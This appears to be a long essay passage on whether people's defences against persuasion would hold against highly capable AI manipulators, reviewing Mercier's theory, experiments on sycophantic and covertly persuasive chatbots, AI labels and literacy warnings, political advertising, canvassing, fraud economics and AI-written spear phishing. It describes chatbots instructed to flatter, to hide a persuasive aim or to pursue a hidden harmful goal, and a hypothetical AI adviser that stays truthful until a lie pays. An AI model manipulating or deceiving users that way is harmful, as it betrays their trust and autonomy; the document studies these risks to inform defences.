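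Mercier's evidence includes two famous scares. After the Korean War, 23 of about 4,400 captured American soldiers chose to go to China, and newspapers credited brainwashing. Mercier thinks probably none of them were genuine converts, since they had collaborated in the camps and feared a court martial at home. The other scare was about subliminal advertising. Someone invented the story of a cinema flashing hidden Coca-Cola messages, and later experiments with real subliminal messages found no meaningful effect on behaviour.

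Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seem to support the opposite view. His team gave people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "a Monishna is a star," and then told them whether each statement was true or false. People distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed the statements at first and needed effort to reject them. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father," people no longer accepted them automatically.

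The fraud evidence gives less support to the idea that people fall back on stubbornness when their judgment is weaker. In the mock scam by Yu and colleagues, among people who talked to the fake agent, those with dementia fell for it more often than those without. If weaker judgment made people stubborn, those with dementia should have fallen for it less often. The group is tiny, and dementia isn't the same as being tired or distracted, but the result fits the arms-race view better.

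Mercier's examples also differ from the kind of manipulator that worries people. Brainwashing and subliminal messages try to disable a person's judgment or get around it. A very capable manipulator could leave the target's judgment intact and supply it with false information. The target would feel neither confused nor suspicious, and so would have no reason to fall back on other defenses.

### Mercier's critics

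Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are not gullible but denies that this makes deception rare. It argues that vigilance has led to more elaborate deception. The review draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh's work on shamans, who compete for believers and so put on increasingly impressive performances.

The review also uses two of Mercier's own stories as evidence against the book. In both, a swindler relied on the target's good manners. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson would greet strangers in New York as if he knew them, remark that nobody trusted anyone any more, and ask whether they would trust him with their watch. Some handed it over rather than insult someone who might be an old acquaintance. Mercier, as a student, gave 20 euros to a respectable-looking man who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet.

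A further criticism is that people who reject claims that conflict with their views are easy to deceive with claims that support those views. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a more extreme case, a group that doesn't welcome dissenters and whose members seem to have become reckless instead of vigilant.

Mercier replies that most false beliefs spread because people find them appealing, whoever promotes them, and that they have little effect on behaviour. Most of those who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a pizza restaurant did nothing more than leave it one-star reviews. When belief and action do go together, Mercier thinks the belief usually comes second, as when people who already want to attack a minority look for a justification. This is a fair point about conspiracy theories, but it applies less well to fraud, where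 victims pay because they believe the story.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, also objected that evolution prepared people for small groups, not for a flood of claims from strangers. Wiblin compared this to junk food, which exploits tastes that used to keep people healthy. Mercier accepted the comparison but found it reassuring, because even with endless cheap food, most overweight people exceed their calorie needs by only about 10 per cent. Mercier also thinks that people today more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. Nearly everyone who believes a conspiracy theory has also heard the correct version.

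Mercier, who admitted to knowing little about language models, expected their persuasiveness to level off not far above that of the best humans. Mercier saw attention as the main limit, because even the most persuasive book ever written would need readers. But Mercier also said that people change their minds in long discussions with someone they have no reason to distrust, and that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could answer each reader's objections in person. The difficulty was doing this for millions of people. A chatbot can, so the remaining limit is the listener's time.

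### A false friend, a stranger and a trusted adviser

Friendship is convincing partly because it takes effort. A swindler who writes to one lonely person every evening for six months can't do the same for thousands. Mercier's example of an honest signal is a gazelle leaping on the spot in front of wild dogs, which only a fit gazelle can do. An AI can be warm and attentive to millions of people at once, so its attention doesn't show what its intentions are. On either view, people are vulnerable until they learn this, but Mercier's theory suggests that they will then discount such warmth.

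Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no warning. Others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

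The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The estimates are uncertain enough that a small benefit is still possible. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who saw the warnings still felt just as understood and cared for. Flattery also pushes people in the direction they already lean, so relying on their own opinion doesn't protect them.

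The second case is a source with no reputation to lose. Mercier argues that people believe a photograph in a newspaper because the newspaper's reputation would suffer if the photograph were found to be fake. A throwaway account has no such risk, so people should mostly ignore it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

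Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points. Labelling the arguments as AI-written made almost no difference compared with no label. Arguments with the AI label raised support by about 1 point less than those with the human label, a gap that chance could easily explain. Unlabelled arguments therefore worked about as well as those from a supposed expert. This counts against the idea that everything depends on reputation, but the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. The arguments also relied on evidence that readers could judge for themselves, and people may trust what they read in a survey more than what a stranger sends them.

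The adviser who has been right a thousand times is the hardest case for both views. Vigilant people look for a good record, but it is much better evidence of competence than of benevolence. Suppose that 99 advisers in 100 are honest experts and one is an equally expert deceiver who tells the truth until a lie is worth telling. Both kinds give a thousand correct answers, so the chance that the client has the deceiver is still 1 in 100. By then the client has probably stopped checking the answers and started asking about bigger decisions.

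Reputation restrains a source that depends on keeping its audience, because one exposed lie could do it great harm. The restraint is weaker if the source gains more from a single lie than the lost trust was worth, or if nobody discovers the lie. A second opinion may not help if the same system wrote it, because people tend to treat reports with a common origin as independent confirmation.

### Does knowing about AI persuasion help?

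If defences adapt, AI persuasion should lose some of its power as people get used to it. Since 2 August 2026, a European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before the law took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that knowledge matters. They recruited 1,500 British adults to chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies, which they had picked because an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive on them.

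Participants who saw a prominent label saying that they were talking to an AI moved 13.1 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw no label moved 12.6 points. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably made little difference because at least 98 per cent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they were talking to an AI. People can be used to chatbots and still be persuaded by them.

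Other research on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion. The survey also describes work by Böhm and colleagues in which people thought an adviser less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

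Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group much more information. Before the chat, these participants read the AI's actual instructions, along with a notice that its goal was to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had orders to hide this goal. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points, about half as much as the others'. They reported arguing back more in their heads but were not noticeably angrier. They also spent slightly longer in the conversation than the group without a notice, so the smaller effect was not due to people leaving early.

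A swindler would not provide such a notice, so a general lesson that people can apply across conversations would be more useful. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a lesson in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive AI, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

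This is the best evidence that resistance could grow with familiarity, because people could learn the general lesson from news stories, friends or bad experiences. But the participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the experiments don't show whether it would still work a month later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their notice may lose its effect as people get used to it. A general lesson may also fail outside politics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce people's over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

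These results don't show that resistance would keep up with a more capable manipulator. The chatbot in the British experiment had no information about who had seen the notice, so it could not adapt its approach to them. A better persuader might recognise a suspicious target and change its approach, perhaps by admitting its purpose and inviting the person to check its best evidence. If a warning always halves the effect, a persuader twice as effective would influence warned people as much as the original influenced unwarned people.

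People can also get help during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the chat window flagged manipulative messages, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. People with this help moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. More than half of the participants used AI daily or almost daily, which again suggests that frequent use alone does not protect people from manipulation by AI.

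Even with the flags, about 40 per cent of participants' messages contained no pushback, and only 1 per cent asked for sources or proof. The flagging tool narrowed the manipulator's capability advantage by strengthening the target. But it can only flag tactics it recognises, so its makers would have to keep up with the manipulators. This is another arms race, but here the target's defences can improve as fast as software does.

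### Do warned people also reject the truth?

Stubbornness protects people from lies but also makes them reject some truths. Wiblin suggested to Mercier that if people could no longer tell real evidence from fake, and had no institutions they trusted to do it for them, the result would be "mass indifference and mass stubbornness". Mercier agreed, but expected that enough people would want the truth for someone to supply it. If he is wrong about that, their stubbornness will itself do harm, because people who have stopped believing what they hear will ignore a swindler but may also ignore a warning about contaminated water.

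The experiments on warnings give some reassurance that warning people does not lower their general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, general trust in AI fell after the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing, whether or not people had seen the flags. But the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the flags.

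Psychologists use the term inoculation for teaching people about manipulation in advance by showing them weakened examples of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became better at judging what was true only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and other fixed content, so the findings may not apply to a conversation in which helpful and manipulative messages alternate.

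A proper test would give people the same warning before they talked to an honest chatbot and a deceptive one, and see whether they still learned from the honest one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Orchinik and Rand, and Smith and colleagues all used only chatbots meant to push people in a chosen direction. The British chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and the notice still halved its effect. To the extent that its facts were correct, people who read the notice were discounting good evidence. There is evidence that people in such conversations cannot tell an AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. If so, a warning can only make them believe less of everything the AI says. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a problem here for governments that want to use chatbots to inform the public, since the notice also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

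## How much skill matters among human persuaders

Part of the survival argument is that human manipulators differ widely in skill but little in the damage they do. Nobody has tested this directly by randomly assigning people to skilled and unskilled swindlers and comparing their losses. The largest body of relevant evidence comes from politics, where researchers have run hundreds of experiments on adverts and canvassers. But these persuaders are mostly open about what they want, and changing someone's vote is different from taking their money, so the experiments are better evidence about skill than about damage.

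Skill could matter a lot even if the average effect is small. If canvassers win an average of one vote per 100 doorstep visits, they might all win votes at that rate, or nine in ten might win none while the tenth wins ten per 100 visits. The survival argument requires something like the first case. In the second case, it also matters whether a campaign can identify the tenth canvasser, because if it can, it will send that person to every door.

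### How much adverts differ

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with the same design, which tested 49 adverts on 34,000 people in 29 different weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. Some people watched one or two current campaign adverts, and others watched an advert for car insurance. Everyone then said how favourably they saw the candidates and how they would vote.

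In Coppock and colleagues' study, the average advert moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. There was little sign that these small averages hid large effects. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. Coppock and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the adverts' true effects on favourability at 0.07 points, so even an advert two standard deviations better than average would move opinion by only about a fifth of a point.

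A single experiment can give a very different impression of how much skill matters. According to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, the largest positive estimate in any week was 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. Anyone who saw only that result might have concluded that that week's ad makers were unusually skilled, but with so many small experiments, chance will produce a few results like that.

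Campaigns also run their own tests of adverts before paying to air them. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations hired the technology company Swayable to do this. Academics later analysed all 146 of its experiments on adverts for or against a candidate, so the campaigns could not leave out the adverts that failed. The table gives the average effect on vote choice and how much the effects of the 617 adverts varied, after removing variation due to chance.

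| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, all races | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

These differences are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. The standard deviation is about half the average, so an advert one standard deviation above average is about three times as persuasive as one the same distance below it. The difference hardly matters for a single viewer, but a campaign that shows the advert to ten million people might win three times as many votes with the better one. The survival argument concerns total damage, so the ratio is the relevant comparison, and a threefold ratio between fairly ordinary professionals means that persuasiveness does vary with skill.

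Both sets of results come from surveys taken straight after people watched the adverts, and effects on actual votes are probably smaller. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where a set of real adverts ran, with more than 1.1 million views in total, and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect on vote share was also small.

### Can anyone tell in advance what will work?

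Few features of the adverts in the Swayable archive consistently predicted success, which gives campaigns little to copy. Research assistants rated the adverts on features that scholars and consultants think important, such as tone, emotion, the type of messenger and the use of facts. The analysts then made 39 comparisons of whether a feature predicted success across elections, and only one gave a consistent, statistically significant result. In 2020, "pushier" adverts did more for a candidate's favourability in both presidential and lesser races, but they did not reliably win more votes. Features that seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020.

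Research outside politics has found similar results. One analysis covered 30 choices that persuaders make, such as whether to use a story or statistics, or whether to stress gains or losses. It drew on 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The typical choice had a correlation of only about 0.10 with persuasion. This means that roughly 54 per cent of people who got the better version would be more persuaded than the median participant, compared with 46 per cent of those who got the worse one.

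Both versions of a message might still be very persuasive, and the choice between them may matter in a particular case. For each choice, the analysts calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall. A typical interval ran from −0.16 to 0.37, and 28 of the 30 included both positive and negative values. A story might be clearly more persuasive than statistics in one case and less persuasive in the next. Accounting for the audience or the setting made the results only slightly more predictable.

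The textbook rules of persuasion are weak, so a manipulator who has to guess which message works will often guess wrong. This gives people some protection, but not from a manipulator who can test many messages and measure the results, because they don't need to know why the best one works.

### What testing many messages can gain

Suppose the average advert has an effect of 1 point and the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about the ratio in the Swayable data. The expected effect of the best advert is then

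average effect + standard deviation × expected maximum,

where the expected maximum is how many standard deviations above average the best of that many random draws tends to be. For 10 draws it is about 1.54, and for 1,000 it is about 3.24.

In practice, tests are noisy, so the advert that scores best may have done so by chance. The right-hand column assumes a typical measurement error of 0.5 points, which is as large as the real spread between adverts. Even that accuracy can require thousands of viewers per advert.

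| Adverts tested | Effect of the best, with perfect tests | Effect of the top scorer, with noisy tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |

Testing ten adverts is worthwhile. Simulations based on the Swayable data suggest that a Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on making and testing alternatives. They also suggest that testing helps rich campaigns most. A vote costs about $200 in advertising without testing. Testing lowers that cost for every campaign, and the best-funded ones then pay about $50 less per vote than small ones.

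The gains come very slowly after the first hundred or so adverts. Testing a million adverts instead of 1,000 adds less than a point, even if the tests are perfect. This supports the survival argument because it suggests that a manipulator with a vast capacity for trial and error would be only a few times as persuasive as an average professional.

However, the calculation assumes a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. If a few messages are far better than the rest, a long search gains much more, and 617 adverts are too few to show whether one in a million is that good. The calculation also assumes that every new advert comes from the same pool, but a persuader could write variations on the best adverts, test those and repeat. Plant breeders do this, and after enough generations their average plant may be better than the best one they started with.

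### The same canvassers in different elections

A conversation should give a skilled persuader more scope than a 30-second advert. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), the review that Simon and Altay rely on, covers 40 field experiments. It also adds nine studies with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In the new experiments, canvassers talked to some voters about the candidates and gave others an unrelated message. Voters later answered a long survey that they had no obvious reason to connect with the visit.

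Within two months of a general election, personal contact changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.58 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). In a large experiment in Wisconsin in 2008, persuasive visits almost certainly didn't increase support for the candidate and may have reduced it.

Kalla and Broockman had evidence against the obvious explanation that the canvassers were bad. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassers from the same organisation had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In August 2016 they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but that effect had disappeared by election day, and similar visits closer to the election had no effect.

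Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election learn all they want to know from party labels and have already heard the arguments on both sides by the autumn. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a visitor with information has more influence. The organisation's skill presumably changed little between Philadelphia and Ohio, yet its effect fell from 11 points to roughly zero.

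A defender of the survival argument can take this as evidence that circumstances limit persuasion far more than skill does. But persuaders can often choose their circumstances. A swindler can avoid situations like a general election, where a well-funded opponent warns every target, and pick a subject on which the target has no settled view and nobody else is offering advice.

Persuaders can also choose their targets. Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with choosing targets from polls, experience and intuition. The estimate relies on a weaker method than random assignment, and they warn that exceptional results like this one could be flukes. If the estimate is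 right, better targeting added more votes per conversation than talking to the average voter did.

### Does it matter who knocks?

Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied doorstep conversations about transgender people in Miami. Canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people face. A comparison group talked about recycling. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and 56 canvassers reached 501 voters across the two groups.

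The conversations made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point "feeling thermometer". That is a larger change than the average warming in Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still present three months later. The conversations also increased support for an anti-discrimination law once the survey explained what "transgender" meant. Voters who had these conversations remained more supportive than the comparison group after watching an advert attacking such laws.

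Broockman and Kalla found that both first-time and experienced canvassers were effective. This suggests that much of the skill was in the method, which volunteers could learn quickly. It doesn't show that the two groups were equally effective, however, and an average of nine voters per canvasser is too few to tell whether the best canvasser was twice as good as the worst.

Individual persuaders are hard to compare outside an experiment. A firm's top salesman may sell five times as much as a colleague because he is more persuasive, or because he has the richest territory. Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson avoided this problem in *The Elements of Political Persuasion* by randomly assigning canvassers to areas before a 2009 referendum on electoral reform in British Columbia. Within each area, some households heard only that there would be a referendum, while others also heard a scripted argument,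 saw an endorsement by a public figure, or both.

Dewan and colleagues studied a canvassing campaign that raised support for reform by about 6 points. The canvassers varied in age and background, but the study found little evidence that some were more persuasive than others. Canvassers' identity does not seem to make much difference either. In eight experiments, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found that people were not reliably easier to persuade when the persuader shared their demographic traits.

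But the canvassers in British Columbia had to use the campaign's arguments, and choosing the argument may be a large part of skill. Dewan and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, which randomly assigned leaders to public discussions about national policy. There, the leader's characteristics often predicted up to half of the variation in the groups' conclusions. The leaders were free to argue for what they wanted, so some of that variation may reflect their different aims rather than skill. Even so, who does the persuading seems to matter more when persuaders can decide what to say, as manipulators nearly always can.

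Sometimes the speaker matters for reasons other than eloquence. *What Persuades Voters?* describes a 2010 local election in which a visit from the candidate won votes, apparently because making the effort was a sign of quality. An equally articulate volunteer could not have sent the same signal. Kalla and Broockman's review puts the effect at 20.7 points, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to 41.

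### A narrow band of skill

The persuaders in these experiments had a lot in common. Professionals made the adverts, and campaigns had already discarded the ideas they thought hopeless. The canvassers had similar training and often used the same script. The results therefore cover only a narrow range of skill, a problem known as range restriction, which limits what we can infer from them about more skilled persuaders.

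Suppose investigators score fraudsters on skill, and everyone they can study scores between 45 and 55. Victims lose £1,000 on average at every score, so the investigators' best estimate is that skill makes no difference. But the data are noisy, and each extra point of skill might lower or raise the loss by £20.

At a score of 55, five points above the middle, this uncertainty is only £100 either way. At 100 it is £1,000, so the average loss could be anything from nothing to £2,000. At 200 it is £3,000, so data that look flat between 45 and 55 are compatible with a fourfold increase in the average loss, to £4,000.

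The width of the band matters because

uncertainty in the slope ≈ noise ÷ (spread of skill × √number of cases).

If the scores had run from 30 to 70, a range four times as wide, the same number of fraudsters would have reduced the uncertainty to £5 per point. The predicted loss at a score of 200 would be between £250 and £1,750. To get the same precision from the narrower range, the investigators would need 16 times as many fraudsters.

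All of this assumes that the relationship is linear. It might instead level off just above the human range, or rise steeply there, perhaps because a manipulator needs a certain level of skill to keep up a false identity for months. Data from between 45 and 55 would not show either change, however much we collected.

The premise also requires persuaders who differ greatly in skill but do similar damage, and these experiments haven't found any. Skill is measured by its effect on a typical target, so two canvassers who move similar voters by the same amount are equally skilled, even if their reputations differ. Finding that canvassers have similar effects is therefore evidence that they don't differ widely in skill.

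Defenders could strengthen their case by measuring ability in some other way, such as by training, experience or pay. Consultants have spent whole careers on adverts that move a presidential vote by less than a percentage point, while novices did well canvassing door to door in Miami. If so much effort has so little influence, perhaps further ability would add little too. Experiments that include both paid amateurs and champion debaters test this better because they cover a wider range of ability.

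### Cult founders and demagogues

All these studies leave out the persuaders who worry people most. In November 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the settlement that the preacher Jim Jones had founded in Guyana, most of them from poison he had told them to take. Adding Jones to a survey of canvassers would greatly raise the average harm while hardly changing the average effect.

An ordinary study would almost certainly miss an exceptionally gifted persuader. If one persuader in 10,000 has such a gift, a random group of 56 canvassers has about a 0.6 per cent chance of including one, and people with the gift may not be canvassing at all. As with the largest fraud losses, ordinary samples are likely to miss the rare cases that could make up most of the total harm.

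Defenders of the survival argument can again point to circumstances, and also to willing followers. The Nazi Party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932. Hitler was a practised speaker throughout, but by 1932 millions of Germans had lost their jobs. Jones's followers chose to join his church, and many spent years in it before they moved to Guyana. Mercier's view that people mostly accept messages they already find appealing fits both cases. The Jonestown death toll also overstates how many people Jones persuaded to die, because roughly 300 of the dead were children and there were armed guards.

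This reply shows that skill was not enough, but skill may still have mattered. Hitler's speeches won few votes in 1928, yet a duller speaker might have won far less than 37 per cent of the vote in 1932. A crisis may multiply the effect of skill, so that a gifted demagogue who achieves almost nothing in good years achieves a great deal when conditions worsen. If so, experiments in calm conditions would underestimate how much skill matters, even if they included many persuaders.

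Researchers could compare the successes with the failures by collecting early recordings of many aspiring preachers and politicians from the same period, and asking people who don't know what became of them to rate how persuasive they are. If, among speakers with similar money and opportunities, those rated more persuasive were more likely to gain a large following later, that would be evidence that skill matters. If not, luck and circumstances would look more important.

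Researchers could also use accidents, such as bad weather that cancels a demagogue's speech, by comparing that town with similar towns where the speech went ahead. A leader's sudden death tests something slightly different, because a deputy inherits the same followers in the same conditions. If the movement carries on as before, the leader's personal talent was probably not holding it together by then, though it may still have attracted the followers originally.

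## How skill and cost change what fraudsters can take

Swindlers keep what they take, so more skilled swindlers should cause their victims larger losses. But swindlers also choose whom to pursue, and that choice depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. Someone may never have been defrauded because she saw through every attempt, or because no skilled swindler thought she was worth the effort.

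### Why a scammer might want to look ridiculous

Many of the emails that offer strangers a share of stolen riches do come from Nigeria, and many of the senders admit it, even though the scam is famous. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) points out that this is odd, since the senders are willing to lie about everything else.

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that a far-fetched first message saves scammers work. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer each reply and keep the story going, and that time is wasted if the person grows suspicious and never pays. Sceptical readers delete a far-fetched message at once, so the few who do reply are much more likely to pay.

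A scammer who spends *c* on each target and gains *G* from each success makes money only if

chance of success > *c* ÷ *G*.

If a fraudster spends $20 of labour on each target and gains $2,000 from a success, a target is worth pursuing only when the chance of success exceeds 1 per cent. If the labour costs $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and even a target who would give in once in 5,000 attempts is worth pursuing.

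Suppose a swindler has a list of a million people. A thousand are credulous, and each has a 10 per cent chance of paying him $2,000 if he pursues them. For each of the 49,000 who are unsure, the chance is 0.5 per cent, and for each of the 950,000 who are wary, it is 0.02 per cent. The table shows what happens if he can tell the three groups apart and pursues only the people worth the cost.

| Cost per target | Persuasiveness | Whom he pursues | Victims | Total loss |
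|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Normal | Credulous | 100 | $200,000 |
| $20 | Tripled | Credulous and unsure | 1,035 | $2.07 million |
| $0.20 | Normal | Everyone | 535 | $1.07 million |
| $0.20 | Tripled | Everyone | 1,605 | $3.21 million |

Cutting the cost raises losses more than fivefold, even though the swindler is no more persuasive. Tripling his persuasiveness at the original cost raises losses tenfold, because the unsure group becomes worth pursuing. At the lower cost he already pursues everyone, so tripling his persuasiveness only triples the losses. The numbers are invented, and a different mix of people would give increases of different sizes, but harm can grow faster than skill when greater skill also makes more people worth pursuing.

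If the fraudster can't tell the groups apart, each person on the list is worth only $1.07 to him on average. If working on each person costs $20, he would lose money on nearly everyone, so he needs something like the Nigerian email to sort them. At $0.20 each, he can work on the whole list without sorting it. He then has no reason to send a ridiculous message, and people who have learned to recognise scams by their absurdity lose a useful clue.

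Herley also found that the number of victims can fall much faster than the number of vulnerable people. If vulnerable people become ten times rarer, an attacker may find only a thousandth as many victims, because he has to be far more selective to avoid wasting effort and so misses most of the people who would have paid. The reverse should also hold, so a manipulator who made more people vulnerable might gain victims out of proportion to his increase in skill.

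### What a clean record shows

In the first row of the table, 95 per cent of the population are wary people whom the swindler has never seriously tried to deceive. They have escaped fraud partly because the labour needed to deceive them costs him too much, so their escape is weak evidence that they could resist a capable attacker with lower costs.

Wary people may be vulnerable to repeated attempts even if, as defenders of the survival argument can answer, swindlers leave them alone because so few would pay. Even the low-cost swindler in the example gets only 190 of the 950,000 to pay. But being unprofitable at $20 only means that each attempt has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. If the chance were 0.9 per cent and the attempts were independent, 100 serious attempts would have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since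 people learn from failed ones, but someone whom swindlers have always ignored has had little practice.

Some people who seem to have escaped fraud are victims who kept quiet. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

### Crude frauds and patient ones

Losses per victim differ enormously between frauds. The figures below are the losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) divided by the number of complaints. They are rough, because some people report attempts that cost them nothing, which probably lowers the phishing figure in particular.

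| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $1,100 |
| Advance-fee fraud | 7,762 | $20,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $24,600 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $40,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $123,000 |

These figures give some support to the idea that more skilled fraud does more harm. Mass phishing is near the bottom, while investment and romance frauds, in which a swindler may spend months building trust, cost victims 36 to 105 times as much. But a crude first message may be the start of a skilled deception. Most people find the Nigerian email comical, yet it is an advance-fee fraud, and the loss from those is large, at $20,100.

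Bernard Madoff's fraud attracted people who would have dismissed a Nigerian email scam. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, spent many years paying older clients with newer clients' money while reporting steady, believable returns. His clients included charities, banks and professionally managed funds, and many came through friends. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients had lost close to $20 billion of the money they had paid in, although a court-appointed trustee later recovered much of it. Few swindlers could match Madoff's real career and reputation, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from his skill at deception.

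The wealth of the target explains part of the difference in losses between types of fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates an executive or a supplier and asks a company to send money. The average loss is about the same as in investment fraud, but the criminal doesn't need to spend months befriending anyone, because companies routinely make large payments. Losses also differ by age within a single type of fraud. In cryptocurrency investment scams, the FBI's figures work out at about $25,000 per complaint for people in their twenties and $202,000 for people over 60. Savings probably explain more of this eightfold gap than age differences in how easily people are deceived, though older people may be easier to deceive.

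Losses also vary with how victims pay. The FBI received roughly 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collects cash or gold from the victim's home, with an average loss of $430,000. These scams use the same stories as ordinary tech-support and government-impersonation frauds, where losses average $45,000 or less. This gap could exist even if the swindlers who use couriers are no more persuasive than the others. Couriers may let them take more from each victim, or they may send a courier only when the victim has a lot to lose.

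Organised gangs deliberately give the richest and most trusting victims the most time and the most skilled operators. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In these scams, a false friend or lover steers the victim towards a fake investment. Workers drop people early on if they seem poor or sceptical, and hand the rest to senior specialists once trust is established. Because wealth, trust, time and skill are combined in this way, we can't tell from the size of a loss how much each contributed.

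In one gang's division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of staff handled first contact and trust-building, mostly by following scripts. As with the canvassers in British Columbia, a good script seems to make up for much of the difference in skill between individuals. But every insider said the most skilled operators handled the final stage, where they have to improvise when a victim resists. Managers with a great deal of money at stake evidently think skill matters there. They might be wrong, or they might just want to keep coerced newcomers away from the money.

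### Trials of AI phishing

Randomly assigning people to receive cruder or better messages keeps a swindler's choice of targets from distorting the comparison. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, with 101 people recruited around universities. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. The participants had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. Each received one of four kinds of email, and the researchers recorded who clicked the link.

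Twelve per cent of people clicked on an adapted piece of ordinary spam. The rate was 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56 per cent when a person could correct the AI's work. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI alone could plausibly be from 35 to 71 per cent. The gap between the spam and the other emails is too large to be explained by chance, and much larger than the differences between professional political adverts.

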